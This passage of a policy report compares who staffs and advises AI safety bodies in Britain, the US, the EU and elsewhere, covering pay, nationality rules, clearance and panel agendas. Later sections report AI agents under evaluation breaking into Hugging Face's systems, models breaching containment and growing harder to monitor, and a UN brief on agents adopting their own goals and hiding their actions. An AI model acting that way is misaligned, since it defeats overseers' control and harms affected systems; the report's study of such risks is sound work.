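A better comparison is between the two evaluation units. The UK institute's Research Unit had about 120 people in early 2026, and the AI Safety unit in Brussels had roughly 36 to 40 a few months later. Both numbers include everyone in the unit, so the definitions are at least similar. By this measure Britain had about three times as many people, although its unit also does basic research and the European one also enforces a law. The gap in absolute numbers probably matters more than the gap in percentages, because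 a small unit can't cover as many subjects, however technical its staff are.

### Who holds the top posts

Kore and Dhawan wrote in 2025 that the leaders of AI safety institutes came mostly from computer science and related technical fields, and that social science and ethics may have been neglected as a result. They gave no counts, and their description does not fit the London institute at the end of 2026.

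Henry de Zoete became the UK institute's director in August 2026. He had been a special adviser in the education department from 2010 to 2013, a non-executive board member of the Cabinet Office from 2020, and the prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. As the prime minister's adviser, he led the work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute. He also founded a company that helped people with their household bills. His career has been in politics and business, including several years in AI policy but no AI research.

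His predecessor, Adam Beaumont, who has now returned to GCHQ, had more direct experience with the technology. He had run an AI research laboratory, according to the government biography *Adam Beaumont*.

Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer when de Zoete became director. He had worked at the institute since its taskforce days, when he was head of safety, although UKTN presented him as a new arrival from the science department. According to his government biography, he began his civil service career with an internship and the Fast Stream, the graduate training scheme. He worked on the response to COVID and on housing Ukrainian refugees. Later, as a deputy director of the Research Unit, he set research strategy and led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams.

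That last job bears directly on whether staff backgrounds shape what a body tests, because it had a career civil servant setting the research strategy for a team made up largely of researchers and engineers. He presumably took their advice, and after three years among them he may have known the subject very well. Even so, someone who looked only at the institute's share of technical staff would have wrongly guessed that a researcher or engineer set the strategy.

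Konstantin Sietzy, another deputy director of the Research Unit, is a similar case. He spent almost a decade at the consultancy McKinsey, working on health security and pandemic preparedness, according to AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*. He also helped the AI Office set up its safety unit. When the institute advertised for a temporary deputy director in early 2026, it told applicants that they did not need to be hands-on technical specialists, although the person hired would be directly responsible for half the unit's teams, including those on chemical and biological risks, human influence and the science of evaluations.

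Scientists do hold senior posts. In mid-2026 the institute's chief scientist was Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind. One of its research directors was Chris Summerfield, the cognitive neuroscientist who had joined to lead its work on societal impacts. Jade Leung, whose background was in AI governance, was chief technology officer until the end of September. She then became vice-chair, an advisory role, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor.

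In June 2026 the institute advertised for two equal leaders: a director responsible for policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer responsible for scientific direction. The director needed to understand AI systems well or be able to learn about them quickly. The pay in the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert started at £230,000, well above the director's maximum, which suggests that the government thought suitable scientists were scarce.

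The arrangement looked a little different in November. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed the briefing *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the institute's directors. Neither made his career in research. This is weak evidence about the scientists' influence, since the June advert gave the policy side the part of the job that involves briefing ministers.

By autumn 2025 the AI Office in Brussels still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, two of the senior jobs that most needed technical knowledge. Applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. The safety unit had meanwhile hired good people at lower levels. Its first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND, and it also recruited Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. At least two of the Office's staff moved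 to the UK institute during 2025.

The US centre has no permanent director, and the people with the most authority over it all have other jobs. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting head in July 2026 after the previous director resigned (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and he still held both jobs in November. Raman is a mechanical engineer and was dean of engineering at Purdue University. Lutnick also invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, according to Reuters. Andrew Kane was the centre's chief of staff in March.

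### The working level

Technical people are much more common further down the hierarchy. The UK AI Security Institute's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind as well as university researchers, according to its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist from Harvard, leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards. The New York Times described the staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. If that is accurate, many of them have expertise outside machine learning.

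A team's name is a poor guide to its members' backgrounds. The eight openings the AI Security Institute listed in October 2026 included an engineering lead for its Human Influence team, which studies how AI might sway people, and a senior software engineer for its team on chemical and biological risks. Large experiments need software whatever their subject, so a body can expand its work on social questions while its records show a growing share of technical staff.

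Conversely, a psychologist who designs experiments on persuasion and analyses the data might well hold a technical post at the UK institute. Summerfield, who has worked at DeepMind but studies the human mind, is as hard to classify as Leung or Beaumont. If the institute counts such people as technical, a technical share of 40 or 50 percent includes some of the expertise that critics said was missing.

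The non-technical half of the UK institute includes a large Talent and Operations team, which handles recruitment, human resources, finance, buildings and computing supplies. The security engineers who protect the institute's own systems also belong to this team. Other staff work on policy and strategy, and the institute says they come from the prime minister's office, the national security community, start-ups and larger companies. Ethicists and lawyers do not make up most of this half either.

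None of these bodies publishes how many lawyers, ethicists or social scientists it employs. The AI Office comes closest, because the Commission lists technology specialists, administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists among its staff, but it gives no number for any group. The list doesn't include ethicists, psychologists or sociologists, which may mean that the Office has none or only a few. The UK institute's published figures only separate technical staff from the rest. The US centre's parent agency has described the centre's work and partners in some detail, but has not published even that breakdown.

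This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether a wider mix of staff changes the work. Critics can say a body neglects social science while its managers point to a few impressive individuals, and both may be right. A yearly table with six rows, one for each kind of background, would settle the basic facts at almost no cost and without naming anyone, though it would need a rule for classifying people like Summerfield.

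### Smaller institutes mostly borrow their experts

Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have mostly built their institutes on existing organisations, so the choice of host matters more there than the institute's own staff.

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre is part of Nanyang Technological University. South Korea set up its institute in 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded laboratory for electronics and telecommunications, and chose Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security, to run it. India planned a network in which a small hub passes research projects to universities and other partners. In these three countries, the working-level experts are largely academics or laboratory researchers, and they bring the interests of their home institutions to the work.

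Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on software and cybersecurity. The institute's first head, Akiko Murakami, had worked at IBM and at an insurance company. Australia put its institute in a government department, which is closer to the British pattern. Leung had travelled to Australia to meet government leaders the year before the institute opened.

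France created no new legal body for its institute, INESIA, which coordinates four existing organisations: the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory, and a government team that analyses digital platforms. On paper, this gives professional measurement scientists an equal place beside the AI researchers, which the larger bodies rarely advertise. However, a coordinating body has less control over its experts' time, because each organisation has its own work to do.

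Canada has the clearest example of shared leadership between a technical expert and a legal one. Part of its institute's research runs through CIFAR, which funds university scientists. When that research programme began in 2025, CIFAR chose Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, as co-directors. They do not test companies' models before release, so the Canadian example can show whether this mix of expertise affects the choice of research topics, but not whether it affects dealings with companies.

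Some institutes have also tried joint appointments with universities, rotating fellowships, and sabbaticals for researchers from industry, according to Kore and Dhawan. These researchers may be counted in a university's or company's staff figures instead of the institute's. Comparing headcounts across countries could therefore make a small institute supported by a large laboratory look weaker than it is.

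## Pay, nationality and security rules that decide who can be hired

The larger bodies advertise many of their jobs publicly, so their adverts show which experts they want and what they can offer. None can match what AI companies pay. The British and American governments have relaxed some of their usual hiring rules to compete, while the European Commission has mostly kept to its usual rules.

### Pay

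In October 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute offered up to £145,000 for an ordinary technical job. Its *Research Scientist* advert divided this into a salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. By August 2026 the salary had risen to £74,605, according to the institute's *Expression of Interest*, but the institute had cut the allowance by the same amount, so the total was unchanged. A new recruit at that level gained only a slightly better pension, because the institute bases its pension contribution on the salary alone.

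Non-technical staff do not get the allowance paid to technical staff. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised a *Strategy Lead* job at £54,415 to £64,995. A technical recruit with a basic salary of £61,620, within that range, would be paid £105,000 to £115,000 before tax, including the allowance.

An allowance for technical staff alone should raise the technical share, because it helps the institute fill technical jobs without attracting more lawyers or policy advisers. The UK institute has money for salaries, though on a tighter budget the allowance could lower the technical share, since one engineer may cost as much as two advisers. Paying all 120 or so people in its Research Unit the full £145,000 would cost £17.4 million a year before pensions, about a quarter of its £66 million budget. A rule holds pay down, but the government makes exceptions to it, as when it offered a chief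 research officer at least £230,000.

The allowance also gives managers a reason to call a job technical. The October 2025 job was on the technical pay scale, although an economist could do much of the work. It was on a team that briefs senior decision makers on where AI is heading, and the work could include surveys, expert interviews and forecasting, on topics such as effects on the labour market. If this is common, the share of the institute's staff classed as technical partly reflects who qualifies for the allowance.

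NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* listed a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 at the US centre in February 2026, 1 percent more than NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* notice two months earlier. The top figure is the general limit on most federal salaries. It is nearly identical to the British ceiling, which is about $196,000 at $1.35 to the pound.

The AI Office pays less. Its 2025 job adverts offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer, though EU staff also pay little tax. Most of the jobs are for contract agents, whose pay follows a fixed scale. The European Defence Agency uses the same grades. Its *Remuneration* (2025) places graduate-level recruits in grade 13 if they have less than five years' experience, grade 14 if they have five to 17 years, and grade 16 if they have more. Those grades started at €4,449, €5,034 and €6,445 a month before allowances,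 according to Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025).

This scale rewards years of work but not scarce skills. A researcher who had spent four years training frontier models would start on the same grade as an operations specialist with four years' experience. Family circumstances can affect pay more than experience does. When the office first recruited technology specialists in 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* gave examples of pay after tax. Someone with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner would get about €4,180 a month. More than five years' experience added €490, and two young children added another €1,500.

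Transformer reported that technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. A package of $1 million is about five times the British or American pay ceiling and more than eight times the highest European salary. The comparison is rough because company packages often include shares and many employees earn far less.

The pay gap is probably widest for experienced machine-learning researchers. Transformer described the EU salaries as decent by academic standards, so a social scientist might lose little income by leaving a university for Brussels. A researcher leaving Google DeepMind could lose most of theirs. Paying both on the same scale should therefore reduce the share of AI researchers on the AI Office's staff, even if its managers want more of them.

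### Nationality

The UK's AI Security Institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. The institute could therefore hire an engineer from France, but probably not a French policy analyst with no previous ties to Britain.

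Everyone the AI Office hires must be an EU citizen. They must also have a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second, and pass the EU's selection test, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). English counts as one of the languages, which suits most applicants from the continent, but an Irish engineer who spoke only English would be ineligible.

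Citizenship rules restrict the search for AI researchers more than the search for lawyers. *Make a difference* (2026), a European Commission advert for a legal officer, required two or three years' experience in EU digital, competition or product-safety law, including hands-on compliance work. Most people with that background are probably EU citizens. Machine-learning researchers come from all over the world, and Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the European pool was "very small". Many European researchers had moved to the United States for higher pay or preferred cities such as London and Paris.

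Transformer also described pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was an implicit political wish rather than a fixed requirement. The Commission's advert for a legal officer supports his view, since it encouraged applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but reserved no jobs for them.

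The US centre employs only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The rule may not cover its guest researchers, the staff of its non-profit partners, or the visiting researchers whom one of its teams takes on through the National Academies. But guests may have less say than permanent staff in what the centre tests next. NIST's *Assistant Research Scientist* advert, for AI evaluation work elsewhere in the agency, listed US citizenship as preferred.

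### Security clearance

All recruits to the UK institute need a criminal record check and basic government vetting, and some jobs require higher clearance. The two middle levels usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten.

These conditions partly undo the institute's openness to foreigners. An American who had just moved to the UK could take some technical jobs at once, but would usually have to wait two years for a job that required Security Clearance, the upper of the two middle levels. The October 2025 research job required it, and applicants also had to be willing to undergo Developed Vetting. At least one job in 2026 was open only to UK nationals, according to an AI-written summary on the Effective Altruism website.

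Clearance requirements also favour people who have worked in security. In February 2026 NIST advertised for a cyber specialist who already held a TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to some of the most sensitive American intelligence. An employer has to sponsor anyone who applies for one. Most holders have worked for the armed forces, an intelligence agency or a government contractor, so the requirement ruled out nearly all academics and probably most AI company staff.

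A body could reduce this effect by hiring people first and getting them cleared later, but clearance takes time and some recruits may not get it. Until then, only colleagues with clearance could see the secret evidence and help decide which dangers to test for, and few of them are likely to be ethicists or sociologists.

### Slow recruitment and short contracts

The AI Office asked technology specialists to apply by 27 March 2024 and expected interviews to run until the autumn. Recruitment from that round was still under way in December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The office probably loses more AI researchers than policy officers to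 delay, because the people with the best alternatives are the least likely to wait.

Senior appointments took even longer. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the AI Safety unit had no head until December 2025, about a year and a half after the office began work. Its new head, Delescluse, had two decades of experience in digital policy.

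Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, became lead scientific adviser in the summer of 2026, about a year and a half after applications closed, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The Commission had first searched among its own staff. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel objected to the internal search, partly because they expected the adviser to have a strong influence on hiring. The safety unit had recruited most of its staff without an adviser by the time Abate arrived.

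The Commission plans to fill about 40 more contract jobs in 2027, mainly in the AI Safety and Regulation and Compliance units. Together, the two units had 71 staff in the summer of 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, so the new jobs would increase their staff by more than half. But the plan depends on the budget, and the Commission can postpone or cancel it. The contracts last one year at first and six years at most, so an engineer who became good at investigating AI companies would eventually have to leave or find a different kind of post.

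American managers can hire faster. NIST recruited for the US centre under "direct-hire authority", which the government grants for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates. Under it, managers don't have to rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. But the jobs are less secure, because new staff may have to serve a trial year, after which they lose their jobs unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest.

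It is hard to say which of these rules matters most. The UK institute grew faster than the AI Office, but it also pays more, accepts more nationalities for technical jobs and, as its chair told Transformer, was set up to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. The US centre is far smaller than the UK institute despite a similar pay ceiling, but its $10 million budget could explain that even if the citizenship rule had no effect.

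By autumn 2026 the immediate obstacle to being hired in London or Washington was a lack of vacancies rather than the rules. None of the US centre's six teams was hiring at the end of September, and the UK institute's only open job in late November was for an engineer to look after its workplace technology.

### What 27 adverts asked for

The table below covers 27 job adverts from December 2025 to November 2026. It counts reposted jobs once, counts each of the four profiles in the Commission's 2026 call separately, and leaves out directors and deputy directors. The sample is incomplete, especially for the UK institute, which had eight openings in October 2026 alone.

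| Expertise sought | UK institute | US centre | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Biology and cyber specialists | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Lawyers and paralegals | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy, strategy and communications | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Social scientists | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethicists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operations, project management and administration | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 7 |

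The AI Office's single advert for technical staff could lead to more hires than all the other adverts in its column, because the Commission has not said how it will divide the 40 jobs among the four profiles. The British zero for biology and cyber specialists is also misleading, because the institute advertised for technical programme managers on its chemical-biological and cyber teams, and the table lists them under project management.

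Social scientists are the hardest to count because the term is sometimes used for policy staff. The UK institute sought a social scientist as a research assistant on its Human Influence team. NIST also advertised for a "social scientist", but the job was to manage partnerships with AI companies and oversee technical guidelines. It required experience in running programmes and negotiating agreements, so the table counts it under policy. In 2024 the Commission likewise described the legal and policy officers it wanted as "social science profiles".

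The opposite happens in the Commission's 2026 call. One of its ten categories of technology specialist, "AI Sociotechnical Specialists", includes social scientists who can run experiments and surveys on AI's risks and benefits to society. Some social scientists who seem to be missing from the AI Office's list of professions may therefore be among its technology specialists.

The adverts also offer evidence on whether a body's staff or its mandate determines its topics. In one case, the government set the topic before the centre hired for it. NIST wanted a scientist to test biological AI models "in accordance with the AI Action Plan", the Trump administration's programme, which gave the centre 17 tasks.

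Job adverts don't show who was hired, or whether anyone was. Jobs that are hard to fill may stay open longer or be advertised again, which could make the experts a body most lacks look like its largest group. Officials on loan from other departments may never have answered an advert. The numbers also don't measure influence. The partnerships manager in Washington, if the centre ever hired one, may have had more say over which models it could test than any of the scientists and engineers it advertised for.

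## Who sits on the advisory panels and what the panels produced

Advisory panels can bring in some of the experts whom the larger bodies struggle to hire, because a professor who would never accept a civil servant's salary may still agree to advise a government part-time. Governments also tend to publish the names of panel members, but seldom those of staff.

### How the EU chose its Scientific Panel

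On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed the 60 members of the AI Act's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They needed a PhD or equivalent experience, as well as expertise in a field such as model evaluation, cybersecurity or the measurement of computing power (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025).

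The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission must look for scientific, technical or sociotechnical expertise, including knowledge of fundamental rights and equality "as appropriate". When two candidates are equally qualified, it must prefer the one whose gender is under-represented. No member may work for an AI provider during the term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any interest that could reasonably look like a conflict, including close relatives' interests, and the Commission must publish the declarations.

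The nationality rules caused the most argument. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, wrote that member states had pressed the Commission into accepting national quotas. Zenner works for Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who wanted a much larger AI Office. Zenner doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job. He wanted specialists in frontier models, including people in their 20s and 30s and people who had tested AI companies’ models from outside those companies. He thought earlier European expert groups had consisted of "AI generalists", with mixed results.

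The European Commission publishes each member's nationality, so it is possible to check how much the quotas restricted the choice.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| No more than 60 members | 60 |
| At least one national of each of the 30 countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area (EEA), if a suitable person applies | 29 countries, with nobody from Liechtenstein |
| No more than three nationals of any of those countries | Seven countries have three: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden |
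| At least four-fifths of members (48 of 60) from those countries | 49 |

Eleven members come from elsewhere, one short of the maximum, so the Commission might well have chosen more outsiders if the limit had been higher. Several of the 11 are the kind of specialist Zenner had in mind, including Yoshua Bengio and Adam Gleave, a British co-founder of the AI safety research group FAR.AI.

But the quotas are based on members' nationality, not where they work, so they are less restrictive than they look. For example, one of Lithuania's two members is Mantas Mazeika, a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026).

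### Members' disciplines

The Commission calls the 60 members "leading technical experts", though they include two law professors (Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard), a philosopher (Judith Simon) and an economist (Jakub Growiec). The Commission publishes members' biographies but no count by discipline.

At least 13 members are AI researchers, if each member is classified by their main current work rather than by what they first studied. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers (ELLIS, 2026). The other three are Bengio, Mazeika and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who works on AI evaluation at Cambridge.

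The true number must be well above 13, because that figure leaves out people such as Gleave and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluation group Apollo Research. At least eight members work mainly in other fields: the four named above, two doctors who specialise in biosecurity (Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu) and two policy researchers (Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage). So the panel is probably mostly technical, but it has more lawyers and social scientists than its official description suggests.

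Both of the panel's leaders, whom the members nominated, are borderline cases. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, trained in genomics and now studies the risks and governance of AI. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, trained as an economist and went on to lead The Future Society, an AI policy organisation. Both count as policy experts under the rule above. Walter Quattrociocchi is harder to classify because he is a computer scientist who studies how misinformation spreads, a subject closer to social science.

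The Future of Life Institute wanted the regulation to require "proportionate representation" of different fields, including AI ethics and social science, but the final text does not require it. The Commission's list of the panel's expertise covers model capabilities, misuse, cybersecurity, risk assessment and computing power, but not fundamental rights. Some panel members could advise on rights, but the Commission may not have intended them to.

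A count by discipline may also not show how closely some members are connected. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the 60, including the chair, work or used to work at one Cambridge research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. One of them is Charlotte Stix, who warned in 2021 about governments depending on companies for technical knowledge. The five have probably read much of the same work, though they may still disagree on many things.

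The panel also overlaps somewhat with the AI Office's staff. Alessandro Abate, the office's new lead scientific adviser, was still on the panel's published list in November.

### Who decides what the panel works on

Members have limited control over their agenda. For each task, the Commission consults the chair and may then appoint two contributors and a rapporteur, who leads the work. It pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

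The panel can act on its own initiative in two main ways. A simple majority (31 members if all 60 seats are filled) can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", the formal warning that can lead to an evaluation. The alert must include reasons and relevant facts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A rapporteur with the support of a third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information from a company, but the AI Office can refuse.

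These rules limit what anyone can infer from the roster. If the panel never advised on discrimination, for example, its members may not have cared about the subject, or the AI Office may never have asked about it.

### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act's Advisory Forum has a broader membership that includes AI companies. The European Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, universities and civil society. The EU's fundamental-rights and cybersecurity agencies and three standards organisations have permanent seats, according to the Commission.

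ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that 36 of the 174 members represent organisations registered as non-profits. ECNL, a civil-society group with its own seat, concluded that only a fifth of the seats go to groups focused on rights and the public interest. This share is approximate, because a trade association can register as a non-profit and a university researcher who studies discrimination may not be among the 36. Rights groups are still almost certainly a minority.

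ECNL also complained about timing. The Commission finished choosing members nine months after applications closed, so the Forum did not exist while officials were working on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk uses of AI in early 2026. Civil society could not have influenced those guidelines through the Forum, even with a larger share of the seats.

In November the Forum elected two co-chairs. The deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, represents the non-commercial members, and an executive at the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata represents the commercial ones. This gives non-commercial members more weight in the leadership than their number of seats would suggest. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the AI Office then asked members to discuss either AI companions or AI agents.

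### What the Scientific Panel has done so far

The Scientific Panel's most visible work followed a security incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. The meeting covered incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones.

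Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question may have come from panel members, who had discussed the subject on 9 October, but the Commission has not said who wrote which questions.

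The panel first met in person on 23 November and discussed how to begin work on evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alerts or published opinions, so the panel's known output after almost six months is mainly questions.

### Did the members or the incidents set that agenda?

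The panel includes people, such as Bengio, who were worried about losing control of AI long before 2026. Someone who looked only at the roster might conclude that the members steered the October meeting towards their own interests.

The timing suggests otherwise. Virkkunen was already citing the summer's incidents in public before the meeting, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 6 October. By 14 October, Euronews had covered them in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). With these incidents to deal with, the Commission would probably have consulted whatever experts it had.

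Groups with quite different members took up similar subjects that autumn. The AI Office's presentation to the Advisory Forum in November covered incidents and the automation of AI research. On the same day, the EU's ethics advisers and its chief scientific advisers published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They called for incident reporting, independent evaluations, and stronger testing and human oversight for highly autonomous systems. Since the ethicists also raised these issues, a concern with control probably doesn't come only from having AI safety researchers on a panel.

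The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions, moved even faster. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September, was about the Hugging Face break-in. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

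The UN brief is weaker evidence than the ethicists' statement, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU one. Both panels discussed loss of control within three weeks of each other, but that overlap partly reflects his membership in both.

A simpler explanation for the November agenda is that its main headings came from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code had already named four risks for companies to assess: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission appointed the panel almost a year later, and all four were on its list of work areas. The members didn't choose these headings, though they may have influenced the details.

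So the incidents best explain the special meeting, and the AI Office's existing priorities best explain the work that followed. Who the members were probably mattered most for the questions to companies, since knowing what to ask about a breach of containment takes some expertise. In November, the AI Office also invited members to propose topics. Those proposals would be much better evidence of what these experts care about, if the Commission publishes them.

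### The UK institute's board and the International AI Safety Report

The UK institute's advisory board does not appear to have published its advice, so outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether the national-security officials on the board had more influence than the family doctor.

The panel behind the International AI Safety Report, the review of research that Bengio chairs, includes representatives of 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). Each government nominates its own representative and can choose a scientist or an official. The panel's mix of disciplines therefore results from about 30 separate decisions, with no overall plan.

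The panel tries to reach consensus, but its report can note dissenting views where disagreement remains. This helps anyone studying influence, because a published dissent shows what somebody objected to. Without one, outsiders have to rely on what members say afterwards, as they do with an earlier EU group.

### The High-Level Expert Group and its red lines

In 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members and asked it to write ethics guidelines. The Commission published them on 8 April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, promptly accused it of ethical whitewashing.

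Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Candidates included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger writes that the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, first asked him gently whether they could remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, and other members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing the term "red lines". By his count, the group deleted three of the red lines and weakened the rest, which became "critical concerns".

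Metzinger blamed the group's membership, which he counted as four ethicists and 48 others, above all from industry. The four were presumably Metzinger, Luciano Floridi, Mark Coeckelbergh and Aimee van Wynsberghe. Ethicists would still have been a small minority under a broader definition of the term that included people such as Karen Yeung, a legal scholar who works on technology and rights, and Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on responsible AI.

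Some parts of Metzinger's account are easy to check. The published guidelines list citizen scoring and lethal autonomous weapons as critical concerns rather than prohibitions. He also made the same complaint before the guidelines came out, so he did not invent it later to explain a disappointing result. His slides for an event at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019 said that there were no longer any non-negotiable red lines and that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated" (Metzinger, 2019).

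Olle Häggström, a mathematician who had worked with him on some of the text, partly supports his account. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) confirmed that their contributions had not reached the final version and shared his disappointment. But Häggström was not a member of the group, so he knew the text was missing but had not seen who argued against it.

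The digital-rights group Access Now, which had a seat, also criticised industry's dominance and pushed for red lines, according to its analyst Daniel Leufer, cited in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. The same article notes that Access Now also receives money from technology companies. The Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, which made it harder for outsiders to judge the problem. The law now requires the Commission to publish such declarations from members of the Scientific Panel.

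Metzinger's explanation is harder to confirm than his sequence of events. Bergmann worked for a company and helped draft the red lines, so the group did not divide neatly into ethicists and industry. How the group made decisions may also have mattered more than how many ethicists it had. If the chair wanted a text that everyone could sign, a few determined opponents could have had a prohibition removed, even with twice as many ethicists in the group.

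In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the same expert group published policy recommendations that called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. Its membership had hardly changed, if at all, so the number of industry members cannot by itself explain both results. Members who objected to absolute limits in ethical guidelines may have been more willing to put them in advice to governments, or the criticism in April may have embarrassed them. The AI Act later prohibited certain kinds of social scoring.

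The Commission does not seem to have answered Metzinger's account in any detail, and little of the industry members' side is on the public record. Despite his accusation, Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject and accepted that companies had to take part if Europe wanted them to follow the rules. He gave much the same view of the guidelines' quality in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, though the article's headline says that industry defused them.

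A year later, two ethicists from the group made a different complaint. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they reviewed the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI and argued that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. If they were right, a better-balanced panel might have produced stronger advice, but officials might have ignored that too.

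The Scientific Panel's rules would prevent some of what Metzinger described. AI companies' employees cannot be members, and a majority can send an alert even if the rest object. But the regulation does not require the panel to publish how each member voted. Without those records, researchers will not be able to compare members' votes with their backgrounds, as they can for drug advisory committees.

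## What the bodies tested and published, compared with who works there

The UK institute has published test results on more subjects than the US centre or the AI Office, and it has the most evaluators and probably the widest range of backgrounds. The US centre has mostly advertised for engineers and for cyber and biology specialists, and it mostly publishes on hacking and measurement. The AI Office employs lawyers and works on rules. Each body's work largely matches its staff's expertise, but a government had also told each body to do roughly that work, often before it hired the staff.

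### Five kinds of test in London

By November 2024 the UK institute had evaluated 16 models. *Our First Year*, a post by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, lists five subjects: cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, what models can do when acting alone, safeguards, and effects on society.

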